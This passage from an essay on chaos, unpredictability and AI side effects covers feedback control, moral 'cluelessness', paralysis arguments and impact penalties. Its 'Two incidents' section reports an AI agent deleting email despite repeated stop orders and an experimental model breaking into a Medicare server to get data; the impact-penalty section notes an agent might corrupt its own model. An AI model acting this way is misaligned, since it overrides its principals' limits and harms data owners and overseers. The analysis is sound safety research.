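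Suppose that a controller can change r by at most 1%, or 0.04 in either direction. Near 0.75, adding s to r adds 0.75 × 0.25 × s = 0.1875s to the next value. To cancel the deviation of −2d, the controller needs

0.1875s = 2d, or s ≈ 10.7d.

Since s cannot exceed 0.04, this works only while x is within 0.00375 of the target. Without control, x lands in that range about once every 180 steps, so the controller may have to wait.

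Now suppose each measurement of x can be wrong by 0.001. A forecast from one measurement is worthless after about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. The controller only has to predict one step ahead, and in one step the error grows to at most about 0.002. Because it measures and corrects at every step, it can hold x within about 0.002 of 0.75 for as long as it keeps working.

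The controller needs the orbit's location and the system's response near it, but it can estimate both from past records without the full equations. It also needs an adjustment that affects the controlled variable, and it must act quickly. If it corrected only every fifth step, the deviation would grow to about 0.032, and the controller would have to change r by 0.34, more than eight times its limit. If it stopped correcting, x could be almost anywhere about eight steps later.

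Heninger and Johnson give a similar condition for controlling people. The controller's signal must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must arrive faster than the errors grow. If the brain amplified the random motion of its own atoms until it affected behaviour, full control of a person would require atom-sized corrections inside the head. This is a good reason to doubt that any agent could control a person completely, but a much weaker reason to doubt manipulation, which ordinary people manage without controlling anyone's neurons. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that influence over a chaotic system ends when contact ends. If human minds work like this, someone under an AI's influence might recover on a nature retreat.

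The second premise therefore needs amending, because an agent only has to predict as far ahead as its next chance to correct its plan. Chaos severely limits what an agent can deliberately bring about in the distant future with a single action, but it places much weaker limits on an agent that stays involved.

### What feedback leaves unprotected

This amendment doesn't cover most side effects. Suppose that controlling one copy of the logistic map happens to shift a second copy, which nobody measures or controls, by one part in a billion. After that difference has doubled about 30 times, the second copy is in a completely different state than it would otherwise have been. The first copy is still within 0.002 of its target, and its records don't show that anything else has changed.

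Agents that work in the world are in the same position. An agent that manages delivery vans can keep them close to schedule by measuring arrival times and rerouting vans when traffic builds up. Each change of route also affects which cars meet at which junctions and who crosses the road when, but the agent doesn't measure or correct these effects. Frequent rerouting may make deliveries more reliable while causing more of these disturbances.

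A more capable agent could monitor more variables, such as noise, accidents and congestion on side streets, and could avoid many side effects that a simpler agent would cause. But for each variable it would need a sensor, a way to intervene, a fast enough response and some reason to care. No agent could meet these conditions for every person and every patch of air that its vans disturb. Greater capability should therefore reduce the foreseeable side effects but barely change the chaotic ones.

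Control can also do damage. Heninger and Johnson suggest that anyone who makes plans has a reason to remove chaos from their surroundings, because plans work better in a predictable world. They compare this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. The long comment on pinball lists ways to get a high score, including steering the ball with magnets, blocking off parts of the machine and reprogramming it. The machine's owner would probably object to any of these ways of overcoming the chaos.

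### Novelty and smarter agents

Open-ended agents are also unpredictable because each product of their search can become material for later ones, a source of unpredictability separate from measurement error. A software agent that writes a useful tool will build its next programs on it, and a slightly different tool would have led to different programs. This path dependence is part of why Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman are concerned about small changes to such a search.

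Chaos and open-endedness can occur separately. The pinball board is chaotic, but the ball never does anything new, and anyone can list its possible positions in advance. An open-ended search run entirely inside a computer may have no measurement error, and its makers can repeat it exactly from a saved starting point. They still may not know what it will produce until they run it, because its products keep being novel in Sheth and colleagues' sense.

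People can estimate how often each outcome occurs in a chaotic system with stable statistics. With an open-ended agent, they may be unable to list the outcomes, and past frequencies are little help in predicting a kind of product that has never existed. They can, however, run a copy of the agent in a closed environment and see what it makes, which nobody can do with next month's weather. The trial will be informative only if the closed environment responds much as the real one would.

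Heninger and Johnson argue that the world is partly unpredictable to any agent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) that an agent smarter than its makers is partly unpredictable to them, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a more intelligent agent, that person could make the same decisions and do just as well, so the agent would not be more intelligent.

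The proof is sound, but it covers only unaided prediction of every decision. The makers of a chess program can predict its next move by running a second copy, and an opponent who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win. Makers can also rule out some actions without predicting what the agent would otherwise do. For example, they can keep a program off the internet without knowing which websites it would have visited.

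Together, the two arguments imply that as agents become more capable, they will foresee more of the effects of their actions, while their makers will foresee less of what the agents will do. Agents will then have expected some of the effects that surprise their makers, and the makers could have learned of those effects by questioning or monitoring the agents.

### Two incidents

The inbox deletion that Sheth and colleagues describe happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Yue had connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to an email account and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing without approval. According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the setup had worked well on a small "toy inbox". The real inbox was large enough to set off the agent's memory-condensing routine, which dropped the instruction. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, Yue told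 the agent to stop, but it carried on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue reportedly had to shut it down on the computer that hosted it.

The explanation rests on Yue's word and may be incomplete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions that were easy to find, and is unsure whether one remained. Yue did test the agent, but on an inbox too small to trigger the condensing step. On either explanation, a trial on a full-sized copy of the inbox, with deletion disabled, would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. The attempt to stop the agent failed partly because the agent worked faster than Yue could send corrections, at about one a minute. Slow control of a chaotic system fails for the same reason.

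The second incident began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run its own commands on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time.

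Three months after the incident, OpenAI was evidently still working out what its agent had done. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, reporting no evidence that the model had obtained credentials. Later that month, OpenAI apologised for the incident and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that OpenAI now listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, though it had found no access to individual patient records.

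OpenAI could have foreseen the general kind of failure, in which an agent that can't complete its task by permitted means tries others, even though nobody could reasonably have predicted that this question would lead to a break-in at that server on that morning. Researchers had warned for at least a decade that agents may ignore limits their designers leave out of the reward. The failed attempt on the health institute in the same run was another warning, and live monitoring might have caught it. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. Such controls would probably have prevented the breach even if nobody had predicted how the agent would get in.

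Nobody foresaw either incident, but it seems that someone could have foreseen enough to prevent each one. This doesn't show that unforeseeable effects are rare. People record an incident when they can trace the harm to an agent, which is easiest when the cause is simple enough that someone could have checked for it. If an agent's email led, through a chain of small disturbances, to a fatal car crash a year later, no incident database would contain it.

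## Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

An email that leads to a fatal crash a year later might just as easily have prevented one. If such possibilities balance exactly, people can ignore them when they choose an action or judge an agent. Moral philosophers have long debated whether the possibilities do balance. The debate is mostly about the expected value of actions, but the reasoning also applies to rare catastrophes.

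Much of this debate goes back to James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an action is right. Shiller quotes Lenman's example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021). Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy eventually leads to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims.

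Being an ancestor of Hitler doesn't make Angie unusual. Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places. Most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably his ancestors. Many other decisions about who lived or had children would therefore have changed twentieth-century history just as much.

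Lenman concluded that an action's foreseeable effects are tiny compared with its unforeseeable ones, which are about as likely to be bad as good. This leaves people clueless about whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's. Most moral theories share this problem with consequentialism, because they give consequences some weight. Moral rules against causing harm face a version of it too.

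### Why the effects neither fade nor cancel

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an action's effects usually become negligible over time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to fading ripples on a pond. If this were true, the foreseeable effects would nearly always be the largest, and people could safely ignore the rest.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replies with an everyday example. Someone walking home stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both reach each place at a slightly different time than they otherwise would have, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child does different things and has different descendants, so the number of people whose identity depends on that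 act of help grows with each generation.

Another suggestion is that the later effects stay large but the good ones almost exactly offset the bad ones. Greaves answers this with the mathematics of random walks, which are sums of many steps that are equally likely to go up or down. The average sum is zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose helping the old lady is worth +1 and also makes a million independent differences to the world, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. These differences typically add up to about 800 in one direction or the other. Helping then turns out better than walking on in about 50.04% of cases.

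Greaves therefore accepts part of Lenman's conclusion, that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two actions will in fact have the better consequences.

### The symmetry argument

Greaves thinks that this kind of cluelessness is harmless, because people have to choose on the basis of what they know, and they can still compare expected values. Let A1 be helping the old lady and A2 walking on. Let E1 be a future with an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century and E2 a future without one. Let p be the probability that A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2, and let q be the probability of the reverse, that A1 would lead to E2 and A2 to E1. If V stands for value, the possible dictator changes the expected value of A1, compared with that of A2, by

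p × (V(E1) − V(E2)) + q × (V(E2) − V(E1)) = (p − q) × (V(E1) − V(E2)).

If p equals q, this is zero, however bad the dictator would be. (If both actions would lead to the same future, the choice makes no difference to it.)

For example, suppose the dictator would do harm worth −1,000,000, and p and q are both 1 in 1,000. The risk that helping leads to the dictator contributes −1,000 to the comparison, and the chance that helping prevents the dictator contributes +1,000. These cancel, so helping is still ahead by its foreseeable value of +1. But if p were 0.001001 and q were 0.001, the difference of one in a million would contribute −1 and eliminate that advantage. When the stakes are this high, p and q must be almost exactly equal for the effects to cancel.

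Greaves argues that helping and walking on are exactly equally likely to lead to a dictator, because every story in which helping does so has an equally plausible counterpart in which walking on does. Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, this rule contradicts itself. For someone who knows nothing about the colours of the books on a shelf, the rule gives the next book a one-half probability of being red if the possibilities are red and not red, but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and any other colour.

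Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted rule. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should still give heads a probability of one half, and medical statisticians routinely start from similar assumptions. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less confident, holding that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning requires it.

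The physics of chaos provides some support that does not depend on this principle. Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, starts from the fact that chaotic systems are "mixing", which means that any group of starting states eventually spreads out over all the states the system can reach. If the weather is mixing, then after enough time

P(tornado | flap) = P(tornado | no flap).

A tornado is equally likely whether or not a butterfly flaps its wings. But because tornadoes are rare, one that occurred after a flap would almost certainly not have occurred if the butterfly had kept still. An action can therefore be necessary for a particular catastrophe without making catastrophes more likely.

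Park illustrates this with the baker's map, a rule that moves points around a square the way a baker kneads dough. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. After two steps, large regions of starting points still end up entirely in the top half or entirely in the bottom half. After 11 steps, the starting points that end up in the top half form vertical stripes 1/2,048 as wide as the square, which alternate with equally wide stripes of points that end up in the bottom half, like the red and black sections on Poincaré's dial. Someone who can't place a point very precisely therefore has practically no influence on the odds that it ends up in the top half, even though a tiny nudge could reverse the result.

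This supports Greaves's symmetry for effects that pass through the weather or similar systems. But the probabilities become exactly equal only in the limit of infinite time, and it is unclear whether human history mixes in this way. Some differences, such as the loss of a species, do not fade with time.

### Hájek's objections

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions whether there is any fact about what an action not taken would have led to. Suppose someone helped the old lady but could have gone to the pub instead. There is no fact about exactly which millisecond that person would have arrived at the pub, or how a coin tossed afterwards would have landed. Since later history depends on such details, there is also no fact about how it would have gone. On this view, neither option is better, so there is no better option for people to be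 ignorant of.

This threatens the way Greaves states the argument, since p and q are probabilities of claims about what each action would lead to. Hájek's own remedy is to drop those claims and use the probability of an event given an action. Suppose that a psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. It is not true that billions of people would die, because the coin might land either way, but the one-in-two chance is enough to make the plan terrible. The symmetry argument survives this change. An event E now contributes

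(P(E | A1) − P(E | A2)) × V(E)

to the comparison, which is zero if E is equally likely after both actions.

Hájek also doubts that people can apply indifference even to cases like that of the old lady, because their probabilities for a future dictator might be too vague to rank the two options. But if someone can say only that p lies between 0.0009 and 0.0011, and is sure that q equals p, the possible dictator still contributes exactly zero to the comparison. If p and q could vary independently within that range, the contribution could be anything from −200 to +200, far more than the value of helping. Greaves's matching stories give a reason to think p and q are equal, whatever their value, so vagueness alone doesn't defeat the argument, though evidence that bears differently on the two actions might.

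### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the old lady's case "simple" cluelessness and contrasts it with "complex" cluelessness, which arises when three conditions hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of A1 would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A2.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

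The main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. In lecture slides, Greaves assumes that $3,000 saves one young child's life, equivalent to about 60 years of healthy life at $50 a year. But saving children also affects the size of the population, which might grow because the children survive and have children of their own, or shrink because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Either change could be good or bad. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Greaves is almost sure that these further effects add up to more than 60 years of healthy life, but does not know whether they are good or bad.

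The symmetry argument does not help here. The reasons for thinking the world has too many people do not mirror the reasons for thinking it has too few, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares this charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the bednets. Mogensen argues that the evidence on their indirect effects is too poor to justify a single probability for each outcome, so a reasonable person should consider a set of probability assignments instead. Under the maximality rule, that person should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set.

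Suppose the bednets do 60 units more direct good than the wish. On one reasonable assignment, their further effects are worth +200 on average, and on another, −100. The bednets then come out 260 units ahead or 40 units behind, so the rule allows either donation. Mogensen thinks the real range is wide enough for this, mainly because of possible effects on the risk of human extinction. On one estimate, lowering that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Mogensen admits that his claim about the range is unproven and rests largely on intuition.

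The maximality rule has a known flaw. Someone who thinks the probability of an event could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 is offered two bets. One pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range, so the rule allows the person to turn down first one and then the other. Mogensen accepts this as a drawback but finds the alternatives no better overall.

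One can also reject sets of probabilities altogether. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that people should settle on their best estimates and maximise expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, interprets complex cluelessness as having fragile estimates, which people can state but would readily revise. Lewis's interpretation seems a better guide when someone has to act, because it points to what further research could change. But it does not make the estimate more reliable, and if one choice could cause a catastrophe, the estimate's fragility may be a good reason to postpone that choice.

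### Sensitive and insensitive causes

The difference between simple and complex cluelessness may come from the kind of causation. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal link sensitive if it would fail under slightly different circumstances, and insensitive if it would hold under many changes. For example, the link between throwing a large rock squarely at a glass bottle and the bottle breaking is insensitive, because the bottle will break whatever is happening elsewhere in the city.

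Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes and complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive ones. Suppose that helping an old lady changes the traffic so that two strangers meet and later have a son. The help is a sensitive cause of his existence, which also depends on countless other details. Nobody could have had a reason to expect this effect from helping rather than from walking on. Smoking, by contrast, is an insensitive cause of cancer because it causes cancer in people with many different histories. People can study such links, so they can have reasons on both sides of a question.

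Simple cluelessness can also arise when the cause is insensitive. In one of Friederich's examples, a traveller on the way to catch a boat comes to a fork in the road with no signpost. The road she takes reliably determines whether she catches the boat, but she has no reason to prefer either. A reliable connection can therefore leave the odds equal when the agent doesn't know which way it runs. A signpost would change the traveller's odds, whereas nobody could have had comparable information about Max.

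Friederich also thinks that Greaves's exact equality is too strict, because helping the old lady makes it more likely that the helper will be her friend in five years or will have fallen in love with her son. Friederich would call a case simple whenever there is no reason to think that either action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better. This fits ordinary judgement better, but it gives up the calculation showing that the effects contribute exactly zero. Greaves could keep the calculation by counting the possible friendship as a foreseeable effect, since helping clearly makes it more likely.

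The distinction lets people address different worries about malaria charities separately. The general fear that saving lives leads to ecological collapse assumes a reliable causal link, and Friederich thinks decades of rising life expectancy and falling poverty count strongly against it. People can also study whether the way a particular charity works causes harm. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, examined whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, create unfairness or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It found that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. The remaining fear, that a child saved by a particular net will grow up to be a brutal military leader, is a case of simple cluelessness.

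People trying to prevent catastrophes also face complex cluelessness. Friederich points out that cutting nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, and that research on dangerous viruses could prevent a pandemic or start one.

Friederich goes further and calls sensitively caused effects ethically irrelevant, because holding people responsible for them would give them hopelessly many responsibilities. This is reasonable as a claim about blame, but people harmed by such effects suffer as much as other victims do. The symmetry argument supports the narrower claim that these effects give no reason to choose one action over another.

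The same distinction applies to agents. When an agent reroutes a delivery van, it can change which two cars collide across town an hour later. This is a sensitive effect, and nobody can say which route is safer in that respect. But if the agent regularly sends vans past a school at the end of the school day, more children will probably be hurt in almost any traffic conditions. Someone can test for this by running a simulation many times with small changes. If the harm consistently follows one choice more often than the other, it is not a case of simple cluelessness.

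### Symmetry and the tails

So far the argument has been about averages, but full symmetry implies much more. If every possible chain of later events is as likely after A1 as after A2, then so is every possible amount of harm. For any level of harm L,

P(unforeseeable harm > L | A1) = P(unforeseeable harm > L | A2).

The tails are then the same, and so is any measure of them, such as CVaR. If A1 has a foreseeable advantage of +1 that doesn't depend on the unforeseeable effects, its distribution of outcomes is A2's shifted up by 1. A1 is then the better choice whether one looks only at averages or only at the worst cases.

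Shiller defends a similar claim about whole distributions of outcomes, assuming that many events are truly random. An action then leaves open enormously many possible futures, and for most actions these are like a large random sample of all the futures that were possible before. Large random samples from the same population have similar proportions of rare members as well as similar averages. Richard's mercy made Hitler himself possible, but it probably did not change the chance that someone like Hitler would come to power in the twentieth century.

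Shiller illustrates how an early influence can fade with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. After each toss, the player keeps the same coin if it landed on its usual side and otherwise switches. After 100 tosses, the probability that the last one is heads is 50.8% if the player started with the heads coin and 49.2% if they started with the tails coin. After 1,000 tosses, the difference is negligible. The influence of each toss fades because later tosses can reverse it. Shiller accepts that some special actions have effects that continue indefinitely.

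Two actions can have the same average outcome but different tails. An action that is equally likely to do great good or great harm has the same expected value as one that does neither, but a much worse tail. So even if an agent's unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, its action may still make catastrophe more likely. Ruling that out requires comparing how likely extreme effects are after the action and after the alternative.

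When comparing expected values, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think that one action makes it more likely than the alternative does, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. Someone can therefore foresee that an action increases the risk of catastrophe without foreseeing any particular catastrophe.

Linking systems together can have this effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 warehouses, each run by its own software and each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. The company then replaces all the software with one agent that has the same chance of failing, but whose failure would make every warehouse fail at once.

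| | Separate software | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed warehouses per year | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that at least 10 fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Choosing a shared agent changes the probability of extreme losses in a definite way, even if nobody can predict which fault will cause the failure or when. The symmetry argument therefore doesn't apply to that choice. If losing every warehouse at once is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one, the shared agent also has the worse average result.

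Many copies of one agent can have a similar effect even if nobody connects them. Greaves and Shiller mostly discuss single choices by single people, but a company may run a million copies of an agent that all respond to the same news in the same way. Suppose each copy's unforeseen effect is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 1,000, and the probability of a total loss greater than 5,000 is about 1 in 3.5 million. Now suppose the effects of any two copies have a correlation of 1 in 10,000. The average is still zero, but the standard deviation rises to about 10,000, and if the totals still follow a bell curve, the probability of such a loss is about 3 in 10. A test of a few copies would be very unlikely to reveal such a weak correlation.

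A small change in the average can also have a large effect on the tail. Hájek compares the possible consequences of an action to balls falling through a board of pegs and collecting in a bell-shaped pile. Nobody can predict the path of a single ball, but moving the release point to the left moves the whole pile to the left. If a bell curve shifts left by a tenth of a standard deviation, results more than four standard deviations to the left of the old centre become about 50% more likely.

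Symmetry is thus a good reason to ignore the unforeseeable effects, even catastrophic ones, of sending one email now rather than a minute later, but a much weaker reason to ignore the unforeseeable effects of giving a million copies of an agent the same rule for when to send email.

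## Rules against causing harm or side effects

Some rules prohibit an agent from causing deaths, or discourage it from changing more than its task requires. Applying them requires comparing what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened otherwise. In a chaotic world, these two histories soon differ in almost every detail, whatever the agent does. A strict prohibition then rules out every action, while a penalty on change may be equally large for every action and so not affect the agent's choice. Both kinds of rule work better if they compare probabilities instead of outcomes, but this raises other problems.

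### The hermit and the shopper

Most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers call a rule of this sort a constraint on harming. It need not be absolute, and it may allow one death to save billions, but an equal or somewhat greater benefit does not justify the harm. Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, argues that nobody could live by such a constraint:

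1. Anyone who stays alive must act. Even a hermit who does nothing but tend a small garden makes millions of movements over a lifetime, and so disturbs the world far more than a butterfly does.
2. Some of these movements will eventually cause or prevent disasters such as tornadoes. They will kill some people and save others, in about equal numbers on average.
3. A constraint that forbids killing one person to save five also forbids killing N people to save N others and oneself.
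4. At least some of the deaths that the hermit causes are of the kind that the constraint covers.
5. The constraint therefore forbids the hermit to go on living.

Nye considers this conclusion absurd and rejects the constraints that lead to it. Living more usefully would not help the hermit. Someone who earns as much as possible and gives the money to charity might save hundreds or thousands of lives, but Nye expects their actions to cause far more unpredictable deaths over the rest of history.

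MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar result without relying on chaos theory, which they call "a red herring" because systems that are not chaotic can also be sensitive to small changes. They note that a drive to the supermarket alters the traffic, and so affects which children other people conceive. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. The more people owe their existence to the drive, the more deaths occur that would not have happened without it, and the more deaths it prevents.

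The argument then uses two asymmetries that most opponents of consequentialism accept. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen add that it is no better to provide a benefit than to let someone else provide it. For illustration, suppose that a death one causes counts five times as much as a death one allows, and that a life saved counts the same either way. If 100 unpredictable deaths and 100 unpredictable rescues follow whatever one does, the totals are

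going out: −500 + 100 = −400
staying still: −100 + 100 = 0.

A shopping trip would need to do foreseeable good worth 400 lives to make up the difference. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to shaking a box of enchanted dice. Each roll either saves a life or kills someone, nobody has reason to expect one more than the other, and whoever shakes the box gets $1. Under the two asymmetries, nobody should shake it.

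They suggest that the best escape is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, where the benefits might be large enough to outweigh the harms. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on an internet forum, objects that this escape fails by the argument's own reasoning, because a longer human future also contains more harm that one has helped to cause. It adds that most people who accept the asymmetries think it is permissible to have children, although a child and its descendants will do much harm as well as good. It infers that the asymmetry between harm and benefit is probably too weak to forbid everyday actions. But if an action's harms and benefits are equal, even a weak asymmetry is enough to forbid it. If a death one causes counts only 1.1 times as much as a life saved, going out still scores −110 + 100 = −10, and most shopping trips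 do not bring enough benefit to make up for that. The essay's reply therefore depends on its other suggestion, that the benefits of bringing people into existence may greatly outnumber the harms.

### Narrower constraints

Another way to escape paralysis is to limit the constraint to harm that people intend, either for its own sake or as a means. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) attributes this suggestion to the philosopher David O'Brien. Shoppers don't intend the distant deaths that follow from their trips, so the constraint would not apply to those deaths.

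Nye had already given a counterexample to this view. Suppose someone can save five people from organ failure either by killing one healthy person for their organs or by fetching medicine, which requires driving over four people trapped on the road. The four deaths would be only a side effect. Nye finds it absurd that a constraint covering only intended harm would forbid taking the organs but permit the drive, which kills more people.

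Nye gives a similar example against a constraint that covers only direct harm. A driver on the way to rescue five people can take either of two roads. Taking the first will crush one person under a platform. On the second, the car will set off a machine with hundreds of moving parts that kills four. The longer chain of causes is a poor reason to take the second road and kill three more people. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a box containing an unknown machine with millions of parts. Someone who presses its button knowing that a particular member of the audience will die has killed that audience member, even though nobody knows how the machine works.

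These examples show that neither good intentions nor a long causal chain excuses a predictable death. They are less convincing about unpredictable deaths. The four people trapped on the road would be much safer if the driver stayed at home, but there is no reason to think that any particular person would be safer if the hermit stopped gardening. A comment on the forum essay makes a similar distinction between two senses of "cause". Every past event helped to cause last week's floods in Lisbon in the trivial sense that a different history would have brought different rain. People who blame carbon emissions mean that the emissions made such floods more likely. If the constraint covers only causes in this second sense, it can forbid the drive without forbidding the hermit to garden.

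### A cap on each person's risk

A rule against causing harm could limit the risk that an action imposes on each person. MichaelStJules lists three versions in a comment on Pablo's forum post *Mogensen & MacAskill, 'The paralysis argument'* (2021). The rule might cap each person's probability of suffering harm of a given size, cap each person's expected harm, or require that the action leave nobody worse off in expectation than doing nothing, perhaps with a little leeway. Unruh (2023) defends a related view in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, on which doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the action doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm.

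Because the cap applies to each person separately, it can permit an action that will almost certainly kill somebody. Suppose a trip gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying because of it, and the same chance of being saved by it. On average it causes eight deaths and prevents eight, and it is 99.97% likely to cause at least one. A rule against actions that will probably kill somebody forbids the trip, but a rule against actions that noticeably raise any one person's risk of death permits it. Nye says that limits on probability can't help because a person who stays alive is almost certain to harm somebody, but this objection applies only to the first rule.

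The same distinction settled part of an online discussion about writing laws into an AI system. One participant proposed a rule against any action with more than a stated probability of making a particular person die more than a stated time earlier than if the AI did nothing. A second participant objected that, if butterfly effects are real, an AI under this rule could never act, even if it had no idea what the effects would be. The first replied that the rule applied to each person separately, and that one action is extremely unlikely to kill any given person. The second then withdrew the objection, but the rule had other problems. The AI would have to make a prediction about every living person before each action, and doing nothing is not a safe default for a self-driving car. The rule would also let an AI kill people by lottery, if each person's chance of being chosen was small enough.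 The first participant suggested adding a limit on the risk to a random person, or on changes in average life expectancy.

MacAskill and Mogensen's main objection to such views is a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town of 100,000 people considers buying an ambulance whose software will not let it brake for a pedestrian when more people on board would die if it stopped. The ambulance would save five more people a year and run over one. Everyone's yearly risk of death would fall by 4 in 100,000, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

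Unruh's condition might exclude the ambulance, because it raises everyone's risk of being run over while lowering their overall risk of death. But a shopping trip also raises the risk of dying in crashes that it causes while lowering the risk of dying in others. Anyone who treats the two differently has to explain which risks to count separately. One plausible answer is that the ambulance's victims would appear in the town's accident statistics as a new cause of death, whereas the shopping trip changes which crashes happen without changing the statistics.

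The cap has two further drawbacks. It permits people to shake the box of enchanted dice if everyone is as likely to be saved as killed, and it ignores how many people an action could harm at once. If the cap is one in a million for each person, an agent may take a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, just as it may impose independent risks that kill about 8,000 of them. MacAskill and Mogensen make a similar point with a button that has a very small chance of killing one person. Someone about to press it should reconsider if they learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. A limit on each person's risk therefore solves the hermit's problem but is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes by itself.

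### Impact penalties

Designers of AI agents often want to limit side effects without listing them all. One method is to subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward, so that it maximises

V − μP,

where V is the value of the completed task, P is a measure of how much the agent changes the world, and μ sets how heavily the changes count. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that designers of such a penalty have to choose a baseline, a measure and a world model.

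The baseline is the world against which designers compare the agent's results. If they use the state of the world when the agent started, the agent will have a reason to prevent all change, including changes made by other people. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's *Low impact artificial intelligences* (2017) instead used a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. With this baseline, the agent can have a reason to undo its own good work. An agent that has cured a disease could reduce its penalty by causing as many deaths as the cure prevented. A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the reason to undo earlier work, but if the agent is driving a car around a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so the baseline includes a crash. Designers must also simulate far enough ahead to catch delayed effects.

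The way a rule measures side effects determines which ones count. Every action rearranges vast numbers of atoms, so counting atoms is useless, and counting only large objects can be worse. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates it has slightly shifted the Earth's balance, which will noticeably move the planets in a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by billions of features that people might care about, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising deviations from their baseline values.

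The agent uses its world model to predict both the results of its actions and the baseline. A simple model may contain only a few links from the agent's actions to the rest of the world, so most actions seem to change little. A more capable agent may discover that everything it does eventually affects the weather everywhere. If the penalty then reaches its maximum for every action, it no longer influences the agent's choices, even though it worked throughout training. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent might corrupt its own model so that its actions seem to have small effects. They found little research on either problem.

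### Comparing outcomes or probabilities

How a penalty behaves in a chaotic world depends on whether it compares outcomes or probabilities. Suppose each of 100 cities independently has a one-half chance of rain on a certain day next month. Anything the agent does now, even sending an email, will make that day's weather independent of what it would otherwise have been. If the penalty is the expected number of cities whose weather differs from the baseline, the email's penalty is 50.

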